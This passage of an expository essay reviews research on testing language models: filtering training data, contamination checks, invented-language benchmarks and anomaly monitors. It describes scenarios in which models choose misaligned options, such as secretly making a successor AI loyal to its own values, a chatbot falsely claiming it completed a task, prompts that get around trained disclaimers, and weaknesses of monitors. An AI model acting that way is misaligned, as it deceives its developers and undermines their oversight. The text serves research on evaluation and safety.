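For a language model, boxing in means filtering the training text. Li and Zhang propose training a model without any "explicit or implicit" data about consciousness and then testing whether it can describe the defining properties of experience. These include ineffability (words cannot fully convey it), unity (sights and sounds belong to one experience) and irreducibility to physics. They would first check that the model understands the relevant words and is intelligent enough, and then compare its answers with those of an unfiltered model. They say that if the filtered model succeeded, we should be as confident that it is conscious as we are that other people are.

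Explicit discussion of consciousness can be filtered out by a program that deletes documents containing "consciousness", "qualia" or "soul". Implicit descriptions of experience are harder to remove because they appear in most of what people write. "She felt the cold before she saw the snow" contains no philosophical term, but it separates two senses, attributes both to one person and describes that person's point of view. Novels, diaries, restaurant reviews and medical questionnaires are full of such sentences. A filter strict enough to remove them all might leave a model unable to understand questions about experience, while a looser filter would leave text that the model could draw on for its answers.

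Vintage models do not avoid this difficulty, since people wrote about souls, dreams and pain long before 1931. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", appeared in English in 1923. Restricting a model to factual writing does not solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) suggests an experiment with WikiBERT, a model trained mainly on Wikipedia, but concedes that Wikipedia has articles about consciousness.

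A model may also pick up a removed concept from related words left in the training data. *Nothing from Something* (2026) asks whether a language model can discover the number zero. It finds that earlier training on ordinary language can help models learn new mathematical concepts faster, and raises the possibility that they transfer the meaning of words like "nothing". If so, removing every zero from the arithmetic would still leave a hint of the concept in the prose. Words like "wake", "hurt" and "notice" could similarly hint at consciousness.

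Text written by another model can pass on traits that a reader would not notice in it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) had a model with some trait, such as liking owls, generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to like owls, even after the researchers had filtered out any references to the trait. According to *Subliminal Learning*, their summary of the work, this happens only if the two models share a similar base model, so it does not affect books from 1920. But reading the training documents is not enough to find out what a model could learn from them if some were written by another model with a similar base.

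Someone has begun a project to train a model in this way. A commenter on the LessWrong post *pretraining an llm without mentions of consciousness* objected that the model's answers would mostly reveal where the filter drew the line, not the model's inner experience. That seems right for a single model, but training several with increasingly strict filters would be more useful. If claims of experience faded as more of the related text was removed, imitation would be the likely explanation. If they persisted, either the filters had missed something or imitation of such text did not fully explain the claims.

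### Training after the filter

What a model writes about itself can come from its first training on text (pretraining) and also from the further training that developers give chatbots (post-training), which can include answers about consciousness. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) tested 115 models for denials of consciousness and argues that training produces them. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) think that post-training gives a model a permitted inner life, with traits such as warmth, and suppresses first-person claims to "unsafe" experiences that the model will still readily attribute to others. Before post-training, model size had almost no correlation with claims of the suppressed kind (0.11). Afterwards, larger models tended to make fewer of them (−0.42).

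The wording of the question can get around this training. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes prompts that direct a model's attention to its own processing without mentioning consciousness. Some models reported experience in nearly every trial with these prompts, while prompts that mentioned consciousness directly tended to produce the standard disclaimer. An invented language might also avoid the disclaimer. If a model denied having feelings in English but claimed them in the new language, that would show the limits of its post-training, but the claim could still come from pretraining. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) suggests that a model may draw on people's descriptions of themselves without any internal sign that it is putting on an act.

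Screening only the later training data leaves the earlier data unchecked. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) taught models five different conceptions of themselves, using 1,200 short dialogues for each. Another model, Opus 5, checked that no dialogue stated or implied a preference, a value judgement, an intention or a claim to experience. The paper concludes that any such behaviour afterwards cannot come from the training data. This is true of the dialogues, but the base models had already learned from other text, and may have picked up there what a character with a given self-conception tends to want.

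In *A Test for Language Model Consciousness*, Perez proposes using the later stage to train a model to answer questions about itself that researchers can check, such as how it will behave in a certain situation or which tokens most influenced an answer. If it also answers new kinds of checkable questions correctly, the researchers ask it whether it is conscious. As a control, they train a second model to answer the same questions about the first. The first model has to do better, since otherwise its answers might be guesses that any outside observer could make. A reply under the post adds that developers could remove all text about consciousness and AI from the training data and explain the idea of consciousness only during the test.

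That control would be hard for current models to pass. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves were stable, but fitted other models about as well as the models that gave them. Even passing would show only that a model reports checkable facts accurately. Perez expects the test to provide at most a little evidence, because the question about consciousness differs in kind from all the questions in training.

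### Removing and adding stories about AI

Stories about AI are easier to filter than traces of consciousness because they tend to contain recognisable names and terms. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used this to test whether models behave badly partly because they were trained on text about AIs that behave badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on ordinary web text. A second was trained on the same text after a program had removed documents about AI and about villainous non-human characters such as HAL 9000. The researchers replaced these documents, about 9% of the main training data, with repeats of others. Two more models were trained on ordinary text plus specially generated documents, which made up about 1% of the data and described AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the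 other.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each with two options, one of which was misaligned, meaning contrary to what the AI's developers intend. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can either follow the developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to its own values. About two thirds of the scenarios came from articles and similar material, and the added documents covered similar situations. The rest came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

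| Training data | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%. The 9% on article scenarios is not very surprising, because each one had about 2,800 added documents. The fall from 40% to 6% on textbook scenarios is better evidence, because it shows the effect spread to situations the documents did not cover. The effect of stories of bad behaviour did not spread in this way. The effects also outlasted post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on stories of well-behaved AIs made misaligned choices in 9% of article scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary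 text.

These results show that such choices depend at least partly on what a model has read about AI. They do not show where the filtered model's remaining 31% comes from. The model may have learned these choices from stories about ambitious people or from documents that the filter missed, or some of them may be guesses. The main comparison also has only one model for each kind of training data. The researchers varied the wording of the questions, but identical training runs might still differ by a few points.

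Tice and colleagues have released their models, so a tester could check the translation argument directly by giving all four the same scenarios in an enciphered or invented language. If the models answer by translating into English, the one trained on stories of well-behaved AIs should still make far fewer misaligned choices than the others. If the differences disappeared, the reason might be that models of this size couldn't understand the scenarios. The test would therefore also have to include ordinary questions with known answers in the same language.

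## Is the test text, or something close to it, in the training data?

Few testers can choose what a model learns from, so most write their test first and then try to find out whether the model has already seen it. They can search collections of training text for the test's words and measure how unusual those words are. Zimmerman and colleagues did both for their invented languages. These checks can show that a model is very unlikely to have recited an answer, but they are much worse at finding text that resembles the test in different words.

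### Searching for the words

The simplest check is to search a corpus, a large collection of text, for an exact string. The largest corpora that outsiders can search contain trillions of tokens, so a program cannot read through one for every query. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that instead uses an index of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the corpus "aabaca", the sorted texts are *a*, *aabaca*, *abaca*, *aca*, *baca*, *ca*. The four that begin with *a* are next to each other, so the program can count the *a*'s by finding the first and last of them. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

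Zimmerman and colleagues used this engine to search eight corpora for 19 strings. Two were general phrases, "natural language processing" (for comparison) and "conlang" or "constructed language", and both had many matches. The second occurs about 421,000 times in OLMo 2's training text. The other 17 came from the tests and included whole answers, distinctive fragments such as *gjyqazkjx*, and phrases that state a rule, such as "word order parity rule". Sixteen of these had no match in any corpus.

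The exception was "0 is the space symbol", a paraphrase of the dan-1 rule that a zero stands for a space. It appeared one to four times in six of the corpora. The examples the team looked at came from a manual for embroidery software and a programming forum. Both seem to be about 0x20 and %20, computer codes for a space that end in a zero.

A search for the whole answer would miss one that is only partly in the corpus, so the team also measured the longest piece of each answer that the engine could find. The engine drops tokens from the front of the answer until the rest occurs in the corpus. For the translate-1 answer, *Mary gjyqazkjx pxmqiMary. PxmqiMary qtojx.*, it found only *tojx.* in OLMo 2's training text, which is five of the 42 characters. The researchers call this measure the recovered prefix length, although here the recovered piece is the end of the answer.

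Working back from the end of the answer can miss earlier matches. If the corpus contained the first sentence of the answer word for word, the engine would still return only *tojx.*, because it would not get past the unfamiliar ending. Here, the separate search for *gjyqazkjx* makes up for this limitation. A tester who relies on the recovered length alone needs to repeat the measurement from several points in the answer.

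### Predicting the answer by counting

A model could also produce an answer that is missing from the corpus by joining short sequences that are in it. To find out how far that would get, the team used the infini-gram engine as a simple language model. It takes the longest ending *s* of the text so far that occurs in the corpus, and counts what came next:

P(w | text so far) = count(*s* followed by w) / count(*s*)

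Suppose the text ends with "Zorbla spoke to her", and "Zorbla" is not in the corpus. If "spoke to her" occurs 200 times and "mother" follows it 50 times, the program gives "mother" a probability of 25%. The program doesn't use grammar rules or meaning. It is an existing surface imitator, so testers can measure its score instead of guessing it.

Liu, Min and colleagues tested infini-gram, a program that predicts the next token by looking up matching text in a corpus. They gave it a corpus of 360 billion tokens, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. On ordinary text, it gave the correct next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, and in more than 75% of cases when it could match at least the previous 15 tokens. A traditional program that looks back only four tokens reached 29%. Infini-gram was good at finishing long words, set phrases and names, but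 poor at recalling facts. Since looking up matching text can predict nearly half the tokens in ordinary documents, fluent prose is weak evidence that a model does anything more.

The program did very badly on the invented languages. Zimmerman and colleagues gave it 12 variations of the dan-1 and translate-1 tasks, some with a shortened prompt and some with the beginning of the answer filled in. At least one corpus favoured a token from the rest of the answer in only one variation, a shortened dan-1 prompt followed by a line break.

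That single success means little. The dan-1 answer contains every digit except 1 and 2, plus a dash, an exclamation mark and a # sign, and the team counted any of these as correct. Dashes and # signs often follow a line break on the web because they mark list items and headings. When the team required the first three characters of the answer to match, the program had no successes.

The program's failures are also weaker evidence against imitation than they seem. It predicts from only the longest ending of the prompt that it can find in the corpus. For an unusual prompt, that is a few tokens, so the rules at the beginning don't affect its prediction. It was almost certain to fail on an answer with such strange spelling. The result rules out an imitator that joins exact sequences, but not one that copies the pattern of a sentence and changes the words, as Redington and Chater's simple models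 did with letters.

### Characters per token

Many developers publish a model's tokenizer but not its training data. The tokenizer gives an indirect clue to what the data contains, because it splits unfamiliar spellings into more tokens. Zimmerman and colleagues used 13 tokenizers to count the tokens in one correct sample answer for each rule.

| Sample answer | Average tokens per 100 characters |
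|---|---|
| Story in ordinary English | 24 |
| Story with an extra verb in each clause | 27 |
| Translate-1 | 53 |
| Story made of rare letter pairs | 62 |
| Dan-1 | 70 |

The order of the rules was nearly the same under every tokenizer, with a rank correlation of at least 0.92 between any two tokenizers, so the result does not depend on one company's design. The tokenizers differed most on dan-1, ranging from 46 to 104 tokens per 100 characters, because its answer is mostly digits.

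The measure detects only strange spelling. The double-verb story looks almost like ordinary English, although its rule is as invented as the others. The first 50 digits of pi would also break into many pieces, yet they appear many times in any large model's training data. Strange spelling makes an accidental match less likely, but it doesn't prove that a text is absent from the training data. The researchers use the count only as a rough proxy. Across 15 sample answers, it correlated moderately (0.63) with the length of the longest match in the corpora.

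### A rule that ChatGPT seemed to remember

The team developed its rules by testing them on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and other models. Weeks later, ChatGPT seemed to have retained fragments of at least one rule, although the researchers had used fresh private sessions as far as possible. The fragments resembled a family of rules, not included in the published results, that replace some English words with rare letter pairs. The researchers cannot rule out that OpenAI collects unusual tasks and that the data reached one of the models they later tested, but they consider this very unlikely because of the timing.

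Another possible explanation is that ChatGPT carried information over from earlier sessions, some of which may not have been private. It can do this without any change to the model's weights, so a separate test of the same model would not be affected. But if OpenAI had trained a new version on the conversations, a test of that version would be contaminated, and searching public corpora would not reveal it because the conversations are not on the web.

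Checking for contamination can itself expose a test to a language model. When the researchers pasted the text of three rules into Google, they found no relevant pages. But for two of the rules, Google's AI-generated summary seemed to follow the instructions instead of describing search results, so the search had evidently passed the text to a language model.

To avoid this, a tester can develop the rules using models that run on their own computer. They can also write extra rules, keep them out of all online services, and use them only for the final measurement. If a model then did much better on the development rules than on equally difficult rules kept back, contamination would be a likely reason. Zimmerman and colleagues kept no rules back, though they point out that new ones are easy to write. Their paper also prints the prompts and the translation answers, so the training data of models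 trained after its publication may include them. A perfect score on dan-1 from such a model would be much weaker evidence against imitation than Qwen's four exact matches.

### Deleted passages that models still complete

All these searches look for runs of characters or tokens. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can still recite a text when its training data contains no such run.

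Researchers trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave it the first 25 tokens of each document and found about 152,000 cases in which it wrote the next 25 exactly. They deleted these 50-token passages from the training data, trained a new model from scratch and gave it the same openings. They repeated the experiment with stricter deletions, which removed any stretch of text that shared a short run of tokens with one of the passages.

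| What the researchers deleted | Training data left | Passages the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of the 50 tokens | 99.95% | 40% |
| Text sharing a run of 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8% |
| Text sharing a run of 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| Text sharing a run of 5 tokens | 69% | 1.1% |

After the exact deletion, many of the surviving passages had near-copies elsewhere. One was the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which other pages quoted with slightly different punctuation or a few words left out. Another was an essay-selling company's advertisement, which appeared on many pages with a different essay title each time. The model put the title from the prompt into the advertisement's standard wording. When the researchers checked a few surviving passages chosen at random, they found near-copies of every one.

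After the strictest deletion, most of what survived was predictable from its own pattern, such as the alphabet, the ten times table or a list of dates. The researchers found no case of a model recreating an original passage that had neither near-copies nor an obvious pattern.

The 40% figure is a share of the passages that the first model could already recite. Those passages are more likely than most to have many near-copies, so the figure does not apply to text in general. The experiment also does not suggest that Qwen could have produced the 26 characters of the dan-1 answer without either working them out or seeing something very similar.

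The essay advertisement is the more worrying example for tests with invented languages. A web forum might contain a puzzle in which *bek* means "cat", *lorima* means "run", the verb comes first and plurals end in *-ti*. A search for *tasu mipro* would not find it. But a model that had memorised the puzzle and its solution, *lorima bekti*, could answer the new question by putting new words into that solution, much as a model put a new title into the advertisement. To find the forum puzzle, a tester would have to search for its structure, which none of these tools can do.

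Developers' own checks for contamination have the same weakness. According to the same paper, OpenAI's check for GPT-4 looked for shared strings of 50 characters, and Meta's for Llama 3 looked for shared runs of eight tokens. The dan-1 answer is 26 characters long, so OpenAI's check could miss a web page with the answer but a differently worded question.

In a second experiment, the researchers added text instead of deleting it. They chose passages that the models were extremely unlikely to have seen, including part of a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and generated up to 2,000 garbled versions of each. In some versions they replaced many of the tokens with random ones, and in others they randomly switched letters between capitals and lower case, which changes how a tokenizer divides the words. They then trained existing models further on the garbled versions, which shared no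 run of more than a few tokens with the original. Even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce a passage perfectly after training on versions in which about half the tokens were random. Larger models generally did better. Training on short pieces of a passage surrounded by random tokens mostly failed to make the models reproduce it.

Nobody would create such data by accident, because making it requires the original passage. But a dishonest developer could use the method to train a model on a test and still report that a search found no overlap.

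In *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, a talk on the same work, Liu (2025) imagines a journalist who persuades a court to make a developer hand over ten trillion tokens of training data. To determine whether the data includes an article, the journalist would still have to decide whether a paraphrase, a copy with misplaced capitals or a Chinese translation counts. Programs can compare texts by meaning instead of wording, but Liu thinks this would take too much computation for trillions of tokens. The same question arises for an invented language, because seeing the test translated into other made-up words may be enough to help a model pass it.

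### Languages that nobody meant to include

The description of a training set can be wrong about which languages it contains. Before 2022, several studies had reported that models trained only on English did surprisingly well in other languages, which seemed to show that they could transfer their skills to languages they had never seen. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language-identification program on the lines of several supposedly English corpora and estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages. One of these corpora, C4, had already been filtered to remove non-English text.

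Foreign text made up only 0.78% of the training data for a model called RoBERTa and 0.22% for one called T5. The program that identified this text sometimes misclassified English. In a corpus of stories, about a quarter of the sampled lines that it classed as foreign were English, often dialogue in non-standard spelling. It was much more reliable on web pages.

Even these small amounts seem to have mattered. Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested how well nouns, verbs and other parts of speech could be identified from the models' internal representations in dozens of languages. For the larger version of RoBERTa, the correlation between accuracy in a language and the amount of that language in the training data was 0.67. Grammatical similarity to English predicted accuracy less well. T5 showed no clear link, perhaps because its tokenizer replaced many unfamiliar characters with a placeholder. These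 correlations don't prove that the stray text caused the skill, and the researchers did not train a model without it.

In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched for translations in the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM's developers had deliberately included many languages in the data, but had not deliberately included translations. The researchers looked for documents that contained both English and another language, then used a program to match sentences with the same meaning. They found more than 30 million pairs of translated sentences, covering all 44 languages they examined, although only 0.34% of the pieces of text they analysed contained such a pair. Some pairs had the same layout that researchers use to test translation, with the name of each language followed by a colon.

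They then trained smaller versions of PaLM with and without the translation pairs they had detected. In a model with one billion parameters, removing the pairs lowered scores for translation into English from widely used languages, such as French and German, by 7.4 points on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. With eight billion parameters, the loss was two to three points in several comparisons. The accidental translations in the training data therefore explain part of the models' translation ability, and apparently a smaller part in larger models. The rest may come from text in each language separately, or from translations that the search missed, since it could not detect matches shorter than a sentence.

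These findings are relevant to a 2023 claim that a Google model had learned Bengali without being trained on it. If the model was PaLM, the claim was wrong, because Bengali is one of the 44 languages and PaLM's training data contained at least thousands of translated sentence pairs for each of them. If it was another model, testing the claim would require checking that model's training data. In either case, "we did not train it on Bengali" may mean only that nobody added Bengali on purpose. Briakou and colleagues found that the more text PaLM's training data had in a language, the more translations it had too, with a correlation of 0.94. So anyone who finds a substantial amount of Bengali in a large web corpus should expect to find Bengali translations there too.

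The main advantage of a language invented for one test over a rare real language is that the training data can't contain hidden text in it. But this advantage applies only to the language's words, because its grammar may resemble that of a real language. An "English-only" model tested on a language with the verb at the end may already have been trained on that word order, since a few million stray tokens of Japanese or Turkish would contain plenty of examples.

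### When nobody outside can search the data

Of the four models that Zimmerman and colleagues tested, only OLMo has training data that outsiders can search, and it was one of the two that failed on dan-1. The four exact matches came from Qwen, whose weights are public but whose training data are not. The direct evidence against memorisation therefore applies to a model with no success to explain. For Qwen, the open corpora are only a substitute for the actual training data.

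How well the open corpora substitute for Qwen's training data depends on how the text might have leaked. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that the answer reached Qwen through a public web page, and that a search of the open corpora would find such a page four times out of five. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. If there is instead a 5% chance that the answer leaked through private conversations with a chatbot, the search leaves it at 5%, because it could not have found those conversations.

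For dan-1, the pattern of Qwen's answers is better evidence than the searches. Thinking mode does not change the model's weights, so a model that had memorised 26 characters would probably be able to recite them with or without it. Yet Qwen did far worse without thinking. Recitation also does not easily explain why so few of its answers were exact, or why many put the emotion mark in a different place that the rule arguably allows. These results fit a model that was working out the answer and sometimes making mistakes, though it may also have been trained on similar puzzles.

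A tester can also give the model the first half of the test and see whether it continues with the second half word for word. The New York Times used GPT-4's completions of its articles in this way in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI. If a model completes a long passage that nobody could guess, the passage or a close copy was almost certainly in its training data. If it fails, that is only weak evidence that the passage was absent, because models cannot recite most of their training data. Zimmerman and colleagues do not list this check, although it would be easy to run on the dan-1 prompt.

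The strongest guarantee is to write the test after the model's weights are public, because the model cannot then have learned from it. With an online service, the tester needs a fixed, dated version, because the company may replace the model without changing its name. A program can also make up the language when the test is run. With 20 consonants and five vowels, there are 10,000 possible words of the form *mipo* or *tasu*, and so about 10⁴⁰ ways to choose a vocabulary of ten. No model will have seen the one that the program picks. The grammar is harder to make new, because there are only six ways to order a subject, a verb and an object, and real languages use all of them.

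## Are the language and the task themselves unfamiliar?

A sentence that appears in no corpus can still follow a pattern that appears millions of times in a model's training data. Suppose a tester invents *lo* for "the", *mip* for "dog", *faku* for "chase" and *dib* for "cat", but keeps English word order and the English verb ending *-s*. "The dog chases the cat" becomes *Lo mip fakus lo dib*. The sentence is new, but a model that replaces each invented word with its English counterpart gets a complete English sentence, including the verb ending. The tester has in effect enciphered English, replacing whole words instead of letters.

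An invented language can have new words but combine them in familiar ways, and translating it can require only familiar steps. String searches and token counts cannot detect this kind of familiarity. A tester also has to check where the words come from, how the grammar works, what the model has to do and what the sentences are about, because a language may be unfamiliar in one of these respects and familiar in all the others.

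### Borrowed words and invented words

*ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 constructed languages that people had made for other purposes, such as international communication or fiction. Sixteen of them take their words from natural languages. In Interlingua, for example, "All human beings are born free" is *Tote le esseres human nasce libere*. The other five, including Klingon and Tolkien's Quenya, have words made up from scratch.

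Twelve models translated sentences to and from English. The researchers scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of letters and words it shared with a reference translation. When translating into English, the ten models with downloadable weights averaged 35.2 for languages with borrowed words and 14.5 for languages with invented ones. When translating from English, the averages were 21.3 and 9.2.

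Some of this gap comes from the scoring, since an untranslated Interlingua sentence already shares the word *human* with the English. Grammar may also contribute, because Interlingua's is close to that of English and the Romance languages, while Klingon puts the object first and the subject last. Still, the models behaved as if they recognised borrowed words. When the researchers added the dictionary entry closest in spelling to each word to the prompt, Qwen3.5-9B gained 9.8 points on languages with invented words and only 5.1 on the others.

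The researchers also estimated how much of each language was in OLMo 2's training text by searching it for runs of eight tokens. Among the languages with borrowed words, those with more text in the corpus had higher scores (correlations of 0.73 and 0.56 for the two directions of translation). Among the languages with invented words, scores were similar regardless of the amount of text. Five languages are too few to establish that exposure made no difference. But the results suggest that a search for Interlingua text would understate how well prepared a model is for Interlingua, because the model has also been trained on a great deal of Spanish and Italian.

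In a second experiment, the team trained Qwen3.5-9B further on eight of the languages, one at a time, and tested it at intervals. The table gives the scores for translating from English.

| Language | Origin of its words | Before training | After about a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlingua | Borrowed | 58.3 | 70.8 |
| Esperanto | Borrowed | 49.5 | 54.3 |
| Ido | Borrowed | 37.5 | 51.0 |
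| Lingua Franca Nova | Borrowed | 30.3 | 64.2 |
| Toki Pona | Borrowed | 13.3 | 59.6 |
| Lojban | Borrowed | 9.0 | 43.5 |
| Quenya | Invented | 8.6 | 68.3 |
| Klingon | Invented | 7.9 | 56.5 |

Jeong and colleagues describe two learning curves. With borrowed words, scores started relatively high and rose smoothly, while with invented words they stayed low for the first 16,000 tokens and then rose steeply. The second curve is based on only two languages, Quenya and Klingon. The final scores are also hard to compare across languages because each language had its own test sentences.

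Lojban does not fit the division well. Its words count as borrowed, but its creators blended pieces of several languages so thoroughly that the results resemble none of them, and the model started almost as low on Lojban as on Klingon. Similarly, Volapük takes its name from heavily altered forms of "world" and "speech", and models did much worse on it than on most other languages made for international use. Models apparently benefit from a resemblance they can recognise, rather than from a word's history. A tester who builds a vocabulary by distorting English or Latin words therefore has to check whether the distortion is strong enough to hide the resemblance.

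### Drawing the language at random

The case for letting a program make up the vocabulary, with its 10⁴⁰ possible sets of ten words, is an example of a counting argument. If a program draws one language at random from a family of N, each equally likely, and the training data covered at most M of them, then

P(the training data covered the language) ≤ M / N.

With a large enough N, the tester does not need to search the training data at all.

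The argument applies only to the ways in which the languages differ. Suppose the program also chooses one of the six orders of subject, verb and object, puts the plural marker before or after the noun, and puts adjectives before or after it. That makes 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 grammars, and so 24 × 10⁴⁰ languages. Languages with the same grammar differ only in their words, so a model that has encountered all 24 grammars has encountered the structure of every language in the family, and the prompt supplies the words as a list.

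To get round this, a tester can draw the structure itself at random. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, did this with languages whose "sentences" are strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*. A simple machine with three states defines each language. It reads a string one letter at a time, and each letter either changes its state or leaves it the same. The string belongs to the language if the machine ends in an accepting state. In one such language, *a*, *b* and *c* stand for 0, 1 and 2, and a string belongs if its letters add up to a multiple of three. The machine's three states track the remainder when the running total is divided by three, so it accepts *bc* (1 + 2 = 3) but not *bb* (1 + 1 = 2).

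The researchers call the languages "wholly unseen" in the paper's abstract, but concede in a footnote that counting the possible machines does not support this. There are only 78,786 three-state machines of this kind, few enough that a large training set could have covered many of them. The researchers claim only that choosing at random avoids favouring well-known languages.

Even 78,786 overstates the variety, because it includes "an even number of *a*'s" and "an even number of *b*'s" as separate languages. Machines that differ only in the names of their states already count as the same. If machines that differ only in the names of their letters do too, 14,708 remain.

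Using larger machines would rule out memory of the particular language. With ten states and three letters there are more than 10²⁷ machines, and treating those that differ only in the names of their letters as the same reduces that number by at most a factor of six. A training set of ten trillion tokens could not have described more than ten trillion of them, so the chance of drawing one that it covered is below one in a trillion. A model could still learn a general method for working out such machines from examples, either from a few thousand machines or from a textbook, and apply it to all the others.

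### When simple programs beat the models

Gupta and colleagues set two tasks. In the completion task, the prompt contains 30 strings from the language and the first five letters of another string, which the model has to finish. In the prediction task, each letter is followed by a mark, 1 if the string so far belongs to the language and 0 if not, and the model has to supply the last mark. For the language with an even number of *a*'s, *abca* appears as *a0b0c0a1*.

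The researchers compared the models with n-gram programs, which search the prompt for earlier occurrences of the most recent symbols and copy what usually followed them. They also ran a program that tries every possible three-state machine.

| Method | Completion | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every machine | 100% | 96.4% |
| 6-gram program | 91.7% | 93.5% |
| 4-gram program | 89.6% | 91.1% |
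| Best language model | 82.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 88.7% (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 83.6% |
| Random string, or always the same mark | 53.3% | 68.9% |

Because the n-gram programs have no knowledge of any language, the researchers conclude that models have learned particular languages but "not a general theory of language".

A control experiment in the same paper weakens this conclusion for GPT-5. When the prompt explained that a three-state machine had produced the marks, GPT-5's score on the prediction task rose from 83.6% to 96.7%, matching the program that tries every machine. The languages were equally unfamiliar under both prompts, so their unfamiliarity cannot explain the lower score. With the original prompt, GPT-5 had to work out what kind of problem it was facing, while the n-gram programs had the method built in.

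Explanations helped less reliably in the completion task. A story about a house with three rooms and doors between them raised GPT-5's score to 87.5%, still below the 4-gram program's, while a technical description lowered it to 66.0%. These figures come from only 30 machines and have margins of error of several points, but they show that the same language can be easy or hard depending on how the tester presents the task. The task therefore needs its own unfamiliarity rating.

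A familiar structure helps a model only if the model recognises it. A person might rate the language based on multiples of three as familiar, because remainders are standard school arithmetic. Yet the two language models that the researchers examined closely did worse on it than on the average machine, and so did the 6-gram program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 explanations of its answers, and none of them mentioned sums or remainders.

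### Perplexity

A person may misjudge how familiar a text is to a model, so testers also look for measures they can take from the model itself. The obvious one is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text and tends to be higher when the text is unlike the model's training data.

However, a text can have low perplexity because it is simple, even if it is completely new. Suppose a text consists of one nonsense word, a single token, repeated 100 times. If the model gives the first occurrence a probability of one in 10,000 and each later one 90%, the perplexity of the whole text is about 1.2. That is far lower than a newspaper article's, though nobody writes such texts. Likelihood has the same weakness in image models. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles, then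 found that the models gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers, which they had never seen. The house numbers vary less, which makes them easier to predict.

High perplexity is no proof of novelty either. A telephone number that appears once in the training data will probably still surprise the model.

To find out how unfamiliar an invented language is to a model, a tester also has to measure perplexity before the prompt explains the rules. Perplexity should fall after the explanation, so a later measurement shows how well the model has used the rules.

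Perplexity is also an average, so a few strange tokens can have little effect on it. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, used it to look for unusual behaviour in conversations with chatbots. It worked fairly well for extreme flattery, where many words are unusual. It failed when a chatbot claimed to have completed a task after the software had reported an error, because only a few tokens revealed the lie. An invented language that differs from English in one small word ending would pose the same difficulty.

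### Distance between internal representations

A model turns each text into long lists of numbers before it predicts anything. Testers can compare these lists for a new text with those for a set of reference texts. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x is the list for the new text, μ is the average list for the reference texts, and Σ describes how those texts vary around the average. The formula counts a difference as large if the reference texts rarely vary in that direction. With a single number, an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is at a distance of 3.

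Feng and colleagues added each measure to a classifier that looks for harmful conversations, with the threshold set to flag only 1% of ordinary safe ones. When they tested it on harmless conversations translated into Swahili, the classifier flagged none on its own, 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with distance added. The comparison is rough because the two measures had different weights in the combined score, but a gap this wide means that they can give almost opposite results for the same text.

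When the researchers added 20 Swahili conversations to the reference texts for the distance measure, the share of false alarms fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, although the amount of Swahili in the pretraining data of the underlying model, Gemma 2, had not changed. The distance depends on which reference texts the tester picks, and nobody can pick a small set that represents trillions of tokens. A large distance shows that a text is unlike the reference texts, which may be a poor sample of the model's training data.

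A short distance is equally ambiguous. The researchers point out that a model's internal representations may lose distinctions that made no difference in training, so two quite different texts can end up close together.

### Counting a model's features

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second program that learns to rebuild a model's internal numbers from a small selection of "features". It has thousands of features to choose from, and usually needs only a few at a time. An unusual text should require more of them, or rarer ones, and the rebuilt numbers should be less accurate. The researchers combined these signs in one score:

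F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ ln((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ).

Here x̂ is the rebuilt version of x, s is the typical rebuilding error, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is how often that feature was active on the training texts. A feature active half the time adds nothing, while one active 1% of the time adds about 4.6 per unit of strength.

The main test had an advantage over most work in this area because the researchers knew exactly what their model was trained on. They trained a small, 25-million-parameter model on simple children's stories without typing errors, then gave it stories with errors. When every word had an error, the number of active features in one layer of the model rose by nearly 30%. With errors in half the words, the average score rose from 528 to 569. With errors in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped heavily with those for clean text, so the score could not reliably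 distinguish individual stories with errors from clean ones.

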